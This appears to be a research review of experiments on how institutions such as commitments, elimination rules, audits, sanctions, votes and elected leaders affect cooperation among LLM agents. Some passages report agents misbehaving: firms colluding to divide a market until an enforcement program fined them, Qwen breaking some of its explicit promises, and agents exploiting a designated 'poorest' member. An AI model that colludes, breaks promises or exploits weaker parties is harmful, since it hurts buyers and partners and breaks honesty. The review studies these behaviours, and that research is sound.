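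The bank's finances help explain why early commitment matters so much in the bank run. The bank starts with 1.125 units of cash. Its other assets will pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if it sells them early. Once the cash is gone, the bank must sell about 1.18 units of assets to return 1 unit to a depositor. Those assets would have paid 1.33 at maturity, when the bank would have owed the depositor only 1.114. Each such withdrawal therefore leaves the bank about 0.22 worse off, and it becomes insolvent once withdrawals exceed 8.48 of the 15 units.

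If depositors holding just over 6.5 units commit to stay, withdrawals cannot reach that limit, and nobody else needs to run. Coalitions secured an average of 6.35 units in the first round. Across all three structures, 82 per cent of trials succeeded when more than 45 per cent of participants' funds were committed within three rounds, compared with 37 per cent when 10 per cent or less were committed. This correlation may not be causal, because agents who are readier to commit may also be less inclined to withdraw.

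Payments reduce the withdrawals the bank can survive because it has to count them as debts. If it promises 0.1 to each of five depositors, that limit falls from about 8.5 units to 6.2. In crowdfunding, payments got 97 per cent of projects launched, more than any other mechanism, but the average launch came in round 3.3, compared with round 1.3 under coalitions, so backers' money spent longer earning nothing.

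Contracts ranked first in the social dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, but paying for commitments ranked last of the three mechanisms here. These results are compatible because the games differ. In a social dilemma, a payment removes a real temptation to defect. In a coordination problem, agents mainly need to know that enough others will stay, and a payment gives them less assurance of that. Contracts were also the weakest mechanism in the stag hunt, though mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B handled them badly.

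It is less clear why unpaid agreements work better than coalitions in debt rollover. Fu and colleagues point to differences in timing and in what the central party owes, but their experiments don't separate the two. A borrower can approach the creditors whose loans come due first, while a coalition relies on those creditors to organise themselves in time. Without a mechanism, 26 of the 29 defaults happened before the first assets matured.

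The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Each model played only five runs of each combination, and a single model filled every role in a run. In debt rollover, unpaid agreements lead by 0.07, less than half the standard error of either average. In bank runs, most of the coalitions' lead over unpaid agreements comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. But when Fu and colleagues repeated the tests on four models under easier and harder financial conditions, coalitions again did best in bank runs, and unpaid agreements again did best in debt rollover. In debt rollover under the harder conditions, unpaid agreements scored 0.77 and coalitions scored 0.25.

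In September 2026, Fu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8, which have superseded the GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 used in the earlier comparison. GPT-4o was already old at the time of that comparison, and Google has since updated Gemini Flash. The newer models often failed without a mechanism, which shows that they still have trouble coordinating. It is unknown whether repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts would rank in the same order with these models, because nobody has reported running the four social dilemmas on them.

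The commitment mechanisms also gave agents more information. Without a mechanism, agents saw only the overall financial position from the previous round and could not communicate. With one, they could learn of new commitments before deciding in the same round. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of information from that of binding promises. They suggest a control that gives agents equally timely information without the commitments. If agents did nearly as well under that control, a bank might prevent a run just by publishing up-to-date figures on who intends to stay.

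## How much does an institution's effect depend on the agents inside it?

Averages over several models can hide large differences between them. Tewolde and colleagues report, for example, that mediation scored below contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Users bring different models to the same platform, and developers keep replacing those models, so a designer needs to know whether a mechanism that works for one population of agents will work for another.

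### Five rules and seven populations

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Yujiao Chen ran the same game with different rules and different populations. Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to pay enough into a common fund to reach a target. If they are still short after the third round, the game eliminates all of them. If they are short after an earlier round, a rule decides who bears the loss:

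- All-or-nothing eliminates nobody before the end.
- The random rule eliminates one agent by lot.
- The vote rule eliminates whichever agent gets the most votes.
- The poorest rule eliminates the agent with the fewest units left.
- The richest rule eliminates the agent with the most units left.

An eliminated agent forfeits its remaining units, so the group can no longer use them. Chen combined every whole-number division of 12 units with every target from 1 to 12, giving 228 contexts. Each population had three agents running on the same model. All seven populations played every context under every rule several times, for a total of 33,924 games. Only the clause stating the rule changed between conditions. The table shows fatality, the percentage of agents eliminated.

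| Population | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Within each population, the safest and least safe rules differed by 22 to 58 percentage points. But the richest rule was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four other populations. A designer who had tested the rules only on Gemini 3 Pro would choose the richest rule and expect to lose about 0.3 agents per game. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the designer would lose about 1.7 of the three agents under that rule and none under all-or-nothing.

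The table also allows a rough estimate of how much a rule's effect depends on the agents. A standard analysis of variance attributes about 44 per cent of the variation between rules to differences that all seven populations share, and the other 56 per cent to differences specific to particular populations. A designer who knew only each rule's average effect could therefore account for less than half of this variation. Other models or rules would give different shares.

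All-or-nothing is a risky default. Five populations lost no agents under it, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41 per cent, when it would have lost 16 per cent under the random rule. The poorest rule was not clearly the safest for any population in any of the 228 contexts, which helps a designer rule it out but not choose among the others.

### Why one rule had opposite effects

Each rule gives agents a different reason to hold back. Under the poorest rule, which eliminates the agent with the fewest units, an agent that contributes early may become the poorest. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. If the agent with 6 units contributes them all while the others wait, it has nothing left and the rule eliminates it. If nobody contributes, the rule eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and the other two still have 11, enough to reach the target.

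Under the richest rule, an agent risks elimination by holding too much. If the agent with 6 units contributes 2 to the fund and the others wait, the agent with 5 becomes the richest and is eliminated. The group then has only 7 units left, including the 2 in the fund, so it can no longer reach 10.

When the richest agent can cover the whole target, its safest move is to do so in the first round, which saves everyone. Gemini 3 Pro benefited from this protection. GPT-4.1 mini's agents often tried to avoid being the richest instead. In failed games, this aim appeared in 55 per cent of their first-round reasoning. The survivors could still cover the shortfall in only 33 per cent of games after losing their richest agent, compared with 96 per cent after losing their poorest.

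Voting was nearly harmless for GPT-4.1 nano but the worst rule for GPT-5.1. In the games they failed, GPT-5.1's agents contributed only 5 per cent of the target in the first round and kept their resources to bargain with in the vote. The agents' stated reasoning fits how they played, though a model's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of its choices.

The rules and payoffs were the same for every population, so they cannot explain these differences. Several of the rules have both safe and unsafe equilibria, and the populations settled on different ones, which is another example of the equilibrium selection problem.

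Chen's study is a single-author preprint about a small game in which agents could not talk and elimination was the only kind of loss. Chen instructed the agents in the prompt to survive and become the richest, which may have encouraged exploitation. The findings come from particular versions of seven models, some already old, and Chen recommends repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

### Naming who bears the loss

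Chen also tested how much depends on the words that identify the loser, using only GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts. One version of the prompt said that the rule would eliminate the poorest agent, and the other left this out. The rule worked the same way in both.

In one-round games, groups lost their poorest agent 81 per cent of the time when the prompt named that agent as the loser and 22 per cent of the time when the prompt did not. Without that wording, average payments rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the target. Overall fatality fell by 13 percentage points, or about 0.4 agents per game, so other agents probably bore some of the losses that the poorest avoided.

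The protection was much weaker over three rounds. Groups without the name lost their poorest agent in 65 per cent of games, compared with 87 per cent for groups with it. Once the first agent was eliminated, the others could see which one it was and work out the rule. At least one agent did so in its reasoning in 43 of the 44 games that Chen checked for this.

Hiding the loser's identity also did harm under the richest rule, raising fatality by 29 points over three rounds. The richest agent no longer had a clear reason to cover the shortfall before being eliminated.

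Chen concludes that naming a target, rather than the payoffs, drives the exploitation. The payoffs were identical, but the agents knew different things about them. Even a selfish agent cannot plan to sacrifice the poorest if it doesn't know whom the rule will eliminate. When Chen removed the dramatic wording but kept the information, groups still lost their poorest agent in 84 per cent of three-round games. This suggests that the information mattered more than its prominence. An experimenter could separate the effects of information and prominence by stating the rule as a formula that identifies the loser without calling it the poorest.

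### Agents that already cooperate

Models also differ in how much they cooperate without any institution. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured this in a game where each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens. The agents had no manager and could not communicate, and every member of a group ran on the same model.

| Model | Cooperation rate (%) | Average contribution |
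|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 8.44 |
| Grok | 16 | 1.52 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0 |

A rule requiring everyone to contribute at least 10 tokens would change little in a group of Claude agents and a great deal in a group of Qwen agents. An experimenter who tested it on only one of these models could conclude that the rule was useless or highly effective, depending on the model. How much agents cooperate without such a rule also depends on the game, since recent models from the same developers consistently defected in the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues.

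An institution can also do harm when there is little room for improvement. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the four-player public goods game for ten rounds, with the same cost of punishment as in the 16-city experiment. Punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine open-weight models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of an agent's points. In most human experiments, punishment raises contributions.

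Part of the reason is that many of these models contributed generously even without punishment. Only one of the 11 models with complete data reduced its contributions over the ten rounds, whereas human contributions usually decline. Five models were still contributing at least 89 per cent of their points in the last round, so punishment could lower their contributions much more than it could raise them.

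Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anybody, and their contributions did not change. Across all 11 models, higher spending on punishment went with larger falls in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). This doesn't show that the spending caused the falls, because agents may also punish more when contributions are already dropping.

The losses from punishing were large in any case. Median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per agent per round. Including this spending and the points removed by others, the average agent lost 10 points per round. Contributions would have had to rise by nearly 17 of the 20 points to make up for this.

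Even the layout of a prompt can change how a population behaves. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Two experimenters could therefore test the same institution on the same model and reach different conclusions about its effect because they wrote the instructions differently. The study is a single-author preprint on small games. It used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, some of them several generations old, so its results may not hold for current leading models.

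### Does the information do the work?

When an institution helps agents cooperate, they may be using the information it provides or responding to something else about the procedure. A reputation system, for example, might raise cooperation just by reminding agents that others are watching. A broken-signal control tests for this by keeping the procedure but removing the information.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, turns this comparison into a formula. For a model *m*, let τ⁺(*m*) be the average improvement from an institution when its signal is valid, and τ⁻(*m*) the average improvement when the signal is broken. The part that depends on the signal is

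Γ(*m*) = τ⁺(*m*) − τ⁻(*m*).

Suppose a group of agents answers questions with 50 per cent accuracy. A directory of who knows what raises their accuracy to 80 per cent, and the same directory with the names shuffled raises it to 65 per cent. The improvements are 30 and 15 points, so Γ is 15. Half of the apparent benefit came from something other than knowing who the experts were, perhaps the extra step of consulting another agent.

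One of Han's experiments applied the idea to checking reports. The test material included a report that was in the correct format but misstated the evidence behind it. The final answer was 50 points more accurate with a checker that compared each report with its source than with one that looked only at the format. Both setups had a checking step, so the difference came from what the checker could detect. The sample was only 30 paired trials, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 30 to 70 points.

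Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, applied a similar control to a signal about the agents themselves. Before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they told each model that the other agent's decision-making was, say, 70 per cent similar to its own. A model might take this to mean that the other agent has a 70 per cent chance of making the same choice and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns an average of 1.4 points and defecting earns 1. On this interpretation, cooperating earns more on average whenever similarity is above 50 per cent.

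The reasoning is controversial, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. If the other agent's choice is already fixed, defecting still earns 1 point more than cooperating. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should still treat its own choice as evidence about the other agent's choice, while under causal decision theory it should consider only what its choice causes.

The models also responded differently to the similarity score. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100 per cent, while GPT-4o chose erratically throughout.

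Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some scores were based on tests of moral reasoning, personality or scientific knowledge, and others on comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent will play. The responses fell into three groups:

| Models | Response to meaningful scores | Response to random scores | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
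| Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated more as the score rose | About the same | About 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 | Cooperated more as the score rose | Mostly ignored them | Positive |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score | Defected at every score | 0 |

For Gemini and Claude, an arbitrary score raised cooperation about as much as a meaningful one. Someone could therefore exploit such agents by inventing a high score. Even DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated in roughly 25 and 67 per cent of cases, respectively, when a random score reached 100 per cent. These rates are imprecise because Kundu and colleagues collected only ten responses per condition.

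Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini both have a Γ of about zero, Gemini because it responded to any score and GPT-5.4 mini because it responded to none. An evaluator who reported only Γ would miss that the signal completely changed Gemini's behaviour but had no effect on GPT-5.4 mini's.

The wording of the score also affected some models' behaviour. When Kundu and colleagues presented the same information as a difference instead of a similarity, so that "70 per cent similar" became "30 per cent different", Claude defected at every score. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Gemini behaved much as before.

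### Auditing honest agents

Audits can fail as institutions either because they can't detect violations or because there are none to detect. Han's experiments include both cases. In a simulation, programmed agents could report either what they had observed or an option that benefited them privately. An audit inspected some of the reports and led to a sanction if it identified a false one.

Auditing 10 per cent of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, and the share of outcomes captured by private interests fell from 67.6 to 39.8 per cent. The audited group also did 13.5 points better than an unaudited group whose agents had better private information. But when checkability was zero, none of the four levels of sanction that Han tried had any effect.

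The audit inequality implies that there is no effect at zero checkability. Finding none therefore confirms that the simulation works as intended, but is little evidence of how language models would respond. Han tested this in a pilot with Llama and Mistral models, which reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Han had decided in advance to expand the experiment only if the models showed strategic behaviour, so it ended after the pilot.

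If those decisions were independent, the true rate of misreporting in that setting is probably below about 0.13 per cent. Auditing such agents would use resources without deterring anyone. The pilot cannot show whether the models were committed to honesty or had not noticed that lying would benefit them. It also does not show that language models are honest in general, because Qwen broke 13.3 per cent of its 143 explicit promises in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*.

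Han did find a benefit when a real language model had to use reports from simulated agents. A checkable audit of 25 per cent of the reports raised the model's accuracy from 46.7 to 80 per cent. Reorganising the same reports into a shared summary made no detectable difference. This shows that a language model can benefit from audited information, but not that auditing would make language models report more honestly.

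### When a stronger model can replace an institution

A designer with a limited budget may have to choose between adding an institution and paying for a better model. Han's second formula compares the two:

*C* = (score of a weaker model with the institution) − (score of a stronger model without it).

In symbols, this is *C*(*s*, *ℓ*) = E[*Y*(*I*⁺, *s*) − *Y*(*I*₀, *ℓ*)]. *Y* is the score on a task, *s* and *ℓ* are the weaker and stronger models, *I*⁺ is the institution with a valid signal, *I*₀ is the setting without it, and E is the average over tasks. A positive *C* is evidence for the institution only if Γ is also positive, because otherwise the weaker model may be benefiting from something other than the signal.

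Han's main test was a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clues, and no single clue was enough to solve it. In the institution, four agents received four clues each and wrote them down, a checker compared every record with its clue, and a final agent answered from the combined table. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and were 58 percentage points more accurate than the larger Llama 3.3 70B working without the institution and using the same number of calls.

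The advantage came from bringing the clues together. The institution was 26 per cent accurate when three agents received only two clues each, and 96 per cent accurate when they received four each. The result is partly a consequence of the design, because the larger model was given partial sets of clues and could not recover the missing ones by reasoning. In practice, a designer might be able to give a strong model all 16 clues at once and not need an institution.

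Han came closer to testing that alternative by giving three stronger models the raw material and having them work out for themselves what the institution would have provided. The tasks were to track changing facts, decide which experts to rely on, and deal with reports from agents that might have their own motives. Γ was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro could partly do without the institution, and DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from it.

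Han concludes that a capable enough model makes this kind of institution unnecessary. That is plausible if Claude did well without it, but Γ can also be zero because a model does not respond to a signal, as happened with GPT-5.4 mini and similarity scores. Each task had only ten paired trials, and among smaller models the benefit did not consistently shrink as size increased. In the changing-facts task, Γ was 0.15 for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.30 for a 235-billion-parameter one, though only the larger model's result was clearly above zero. Like Chen's study, Han's is a single-author preprint that relies mostly on small artificial tasks.

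Substitution also makes more sense for some problems than for others. In the clue puzzle, the agents share a goal and lack only information, so a model that can reconstruct the information doesn't need help. In a social dilemma, agents may understand the situation perfectly and still gain by defecting. Tewolde argues that better reasoning doesn't remove this conflict, and cites work by Li and Shirado in which models optimised for reasoning cooperated less. In Chen's game, only the populations of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the strongest general models of the seven, lost agents under all-or-nothing, and they also lost their poorest agent most often under the poorest rule. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that stronger models will need fewer rules against exploitation.

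Other institutions work only if the agents are capable enough to use them. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) organised agents into structures modelled on seven historical governments and gave them office tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars. In the structure based on Tang-dynasty China, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer can send it back for revision, and six agents carry it out. This was the best structure for MiniMax M2.5, scoring 88.2 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it was the worst, scoring 27.2 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a single Gemini agent.

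With a third model, Kimi K2.5, the reviewer sometimes rejected proposals 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before the reviewer approved anything. Review can correct errors only if the planner can produce a proposal the reviewer will accept; otherwise it adds work without completing the task.

How much the structure mattered also depended on the task. On the first set of tasks, the best and worst structures for each model were 57 to 61 points apart. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gap was 8 to 12 points, and the Tang structure was not the best for any model. Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, structure and task set once, so some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance. They also gave the agents in each structure different personas to match their historical roles, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of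 the agents.

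## Does it matter whether rules are only stated, enforced from outside, or chosen by the agents?

In most experiments so far, the experimenter wrote the rules and enforced them. A platform may instead only tell its agents what they must not do, or let them choose the rules they live under.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* reports an experiment in which two language models play firms that sell the same two products. The firms compete in a Cournot market, where both decide each round how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the total on sale rises. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits.

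The experiment replicates earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms have a reason to collude. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product sold. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, they earn about 1,444 each per round and both products sell for 63.3. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, they earn 1,800 each and the price rises to 70. If one firm then sells 20 units of its rival's product, it gains 200 and costs the rival 600. Dividing the market is therefore cooperation in a social dilemma between the firms, but it raises prices for buyers, so the institution here is meant to prevent that cooperation.

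The experiment compares three regimes:

- **No governance.** The firms simply try to maximise profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt also contains a fixed text forbidding collusion and market division, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores it.
- **Enforced rules.** A public rulebook sets out warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. A program checks the firms' output for signs of collusion, applies the penalties and records them in a permanent log. Fines start at 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round and rise to 100 per cent. Firms can regain good standing by competing again.

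In the example, a first fine would cost a firm 630, while dividing the market adds only 356 to its profit. By the same reasoning as for audits, that fine would deter a firm that expects the program to catch it at least 56 per cent of the time.

The outcome measure is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's sales are, both relative to the competitive outcome. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. In the example, it is 0.54 under competition and 1 if the firms divide the market completely, an increase of 86 per cent. Any increase above 80 per cent counts as severe.

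The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, with 90 runs per regime.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (%) | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it didn't work mainly as a threat. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines themselves, so the drop doesn't measure how much buyers gained.

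The tier may also exaggerate the benefit to buyers, because it is based on the same specialisation and concentration that the program checks for. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of each product. The price is still 70 and each firm earns 1,500, which is more than under competition. The program might fine these firms, because it also checks for quantities that stay too similar for too long, but their collusion tier would still be 0, which counts as competitive.

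The firms under enforcement also got more information. Each round they read a notice explaining what the program monitored, whether they were under review and how to recover from a penalty, while the firms under the written ban saw the same text every time. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement was due to the fines.

### People who move to a group with sanctions

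The firms had no say in whether to have fines. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes the experiment in detail.

In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, and played a public goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Members of the group with sanctions could pay 1 point to take 3 points from another member or to give another member 1 point. Everyone earned 40 points per round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everybody contributed everything.

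At first, only 36.9 per cent of participants chose the group with sanctions. They earned less than the others in the first round, an average of 38.1 points compared with 44.4, because they punished so much. But contributions in the group without sanctions soon collapsed. From the fifth round on, high contributors under sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group. By the last round, 92.9 per cent of participants had chosen sanctions and were contributing 19.4 of their 20 points, while those who remained in the other group contributed nothing.

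The sanctions may not explain the whole difference of 19.4 points. In the first round, before anyone had punished anybody, the people who chose sanctions already contributed 12.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the other group. They may have been more cooperative to begin with, or they may have contributed more because they expected punishment. Later moves give better evidence that the sanctions mattered, because they show the same person in both groups. When people moved to the group with sanctions, 80.3 per cent raised their contributions, and 27.1 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. This evidence is not conclusive either, because people chose when to move, and some may have moved because they had already decided to cooperate.

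Gürerk also reports follow-up experiments in which the group with sanctions did as well as before when members could punish but not reward. When they could only reward, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels. In another version, participants learned beforehand how the punishing group had done in an earlier experiment. They were less reluctant to join it, reached full cooperation sooner and wasted less on punishment.

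### The effect of having voted for a rule

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of a rule from the effect of choosing it. Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected on a cooperator. Mutual cooperation earned each player 50 points, and mutual defection earned each 40. Defecting on a cooperator earned 60, which the 12-point fine reduced to 48.

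The computer then selected at random whether to count the votes. If the votes didn't count, it selected at random whether to impose the fine. Participants learned whether there would be a fine and whether it had been set by their votes or by the computer, then played ten more rounds.

This was necessary because a group that votes for a fine contains more people who want one. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who voted for a fine cooperate under it, and 40 per cent of those who voted against it do, whether their group chose the fine or had it imposed. If half of all participants support the fine, an average of 60 per cent of members will cooperate in groups that have it imposed, compared with 70 per cent in groups that adopt it by three votes to one. This difference is due entirely to who is in each group, but it could be mistaken for an effect of voting.

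Dal Bó and colleagues write a person's chance of cooperating as *c*(*m*, *p*, *v*, *μ*). Here *m* is whether the votes or the computer decided, *p* is the payoffs, *v* is how the person voted, and *μ* is everything about the person that the researchers can't see. Because the computer ignored votes at random, people who voted the same way should have the same mix of hidden characteristics in both cases. The effect of choosing the fine is therefore

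E[*c* | votes decided, fine, *v*] − E[*c* | computer decided, fine, *v*].

After this correction, the fine still raised cooperation by 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it than when it was imposed. For example, if an imposed fine raised cooperation by 15 percentage points, the same fine would raise it by 21 points after a vote.

One possible reason is that the vote changed what people expected one another to do. Even with the fine, a player should cooperate only if they think there is at least a 94 per cent chance that their partner will too, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Learning that the group has chosen the fine may make cooperation the obvious equilibrium to aim for. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, is consistent with this. It confirmed the result in the 2010 data using a different method, but found no effect of voting in an experiment where people worked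 at a task and had nothing to coordinate, because their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

When agents choose their own institution, the difference in cooperation between groups that have it and groups that don't has three parts: the difference that would exist without the rule, the effect of the rule itself, and the effect of choosing it. Suppose that groups which would adopt a rule cooperate 50 per cent of the time without it, and groups which would reject it cooperate 30 per cent of the time. If imposing the rule on the adopters adds 15 percentage points and letting them choose it adds another 6, they will cooperate 71 per cent of the time. That is 41 points more than the groups that reject the rule, but 20 of those points would exist without it.

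| Source of the difference | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adopters were already more cooperative | 20 |
| Effect of the rule when imposed | 15 |
| Extra effect of having chosen it | 6 |
| Total difference between adopters and others | 41 |

If a platform saw the 41-point difference and imposed the rule on everyone, it would gain only 15 points in the groups that would have adopted the rule anyway, and perhaps less in the others. Communities in field studies usually chose their own rules too, so comparisons between them have the same problem.

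### Language models that choose between the two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach gave people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose whether to join the group with sanctions. The sanctions and payoffs were the same as in the human experiment. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

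| Model | Chose sanctions (%) | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders (%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100 | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

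The bottom three rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, but only o1-mini free-rode (contributed 5 points or less) most of the time. The o3-mini agents usually gave about half their points whatever happened. Two other reasoning settings, o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning, free-rode 51 and 30 per cent of the time, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current reasoning models would choose.

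Choosing sanctions did not guarantee cooperation. With medium reasoning, o3-mini chose sanctions every time but contributed less than GPT-4o mini, which chose them in 59 per cent of cases. Llama's agents contributed the most but did not earn the most. Under the game's payoff formula, their contributions were worth 51.2 points per round before any punishment, but they earned 46.8. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 points less and earned more because they almost never punished.

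People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more than it punished. In Gürerk's follow-up, rewards alone failed to keep people contributing, so it is surprising that they were enough for Llama. Its agents may have contributed because of the rewards, or they may have been generous anyway and liked rewarding one another. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the models that chose sanctions most often may also have been the most cooperative without them. Assigning Llama agents to the group without sanctions would show which explanation is right.

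### Elected leaders

Agents can also choose who leads them. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a modified version of GovSim, a simulated commons introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Agents harvest a shared resource that regrows each round, but it collapses for good if they take too much.

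In most of the simulations, eight agents shared the resource for up to six rounds. Four of them were candidates, each with a written personality ranging from altruistic to competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group but did not bind anyone. Faulkner and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare groups that held these elections with groups that had one permanent leader and groups that had no leader.

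Over 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted more than twice as long. They also harvested 16.7 per cent more than groups with permanent leaders. But the second comparison depends heavily on who the permanent leaders were, as the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived |
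|---|---|---|
| Permanent, aims for the good of the group | 220.6 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 |

The four kinds of permanent leader average 167.2, less than elected leaders achieved. Excluding the competitive leader raises their average to 189.2, more than elected leaders achieved. Elections therefore helped in this setting by keeping bad leaders out of power, but a designer who could appoint a good leader would have done better without elections. The benefit also depends on the candidates. When the instructions allowed GPT-4o agents to deceive one another and most candidates were selfish, groups harvested 121.9 with elections, barely more than the 117.5 harvested with no leader.

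The groups that held elections also had a different mix of agents. Half of their agents were candidates with their own personalities, who kept harvesting even if they lost, while groups without leaders consisted entirely of neutral agents. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the election by keeping the same four candidates and picking the leader at random.

### Laws that agents write themselves

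The winning policies in these elections were only advice. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents in the same kind of simulation pass laws that the software enforced. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to avoid starving. After each harvest, they could propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tested each proposal and showed the agents what it would do before they voted. Laws that won a majority remained in force in later rounds. They could limit catches, fine agents, move savings around or expel a member. Agents could keep adding laws but could not change the voting procedure.

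Rehm ran 40 games under each condition, using eight models, and counted a game as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Total need per round | Success without laws (%) | Success with laws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Too small for everyone | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0 | 2.5 |

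Writing laws seemed to help when there were enough fish, but the evidence is weak. The improvement was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for running six tests (p = 0.21). Laws made no clear difference in the other two settings.

In the smallest fishery, 28 units can feed only four agents. The group could survive by expelling someone early, and agents often proposed this. Across all three fisheries, about a sixth of proposals would have expelled an agent named in the checker's preview. Only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits.

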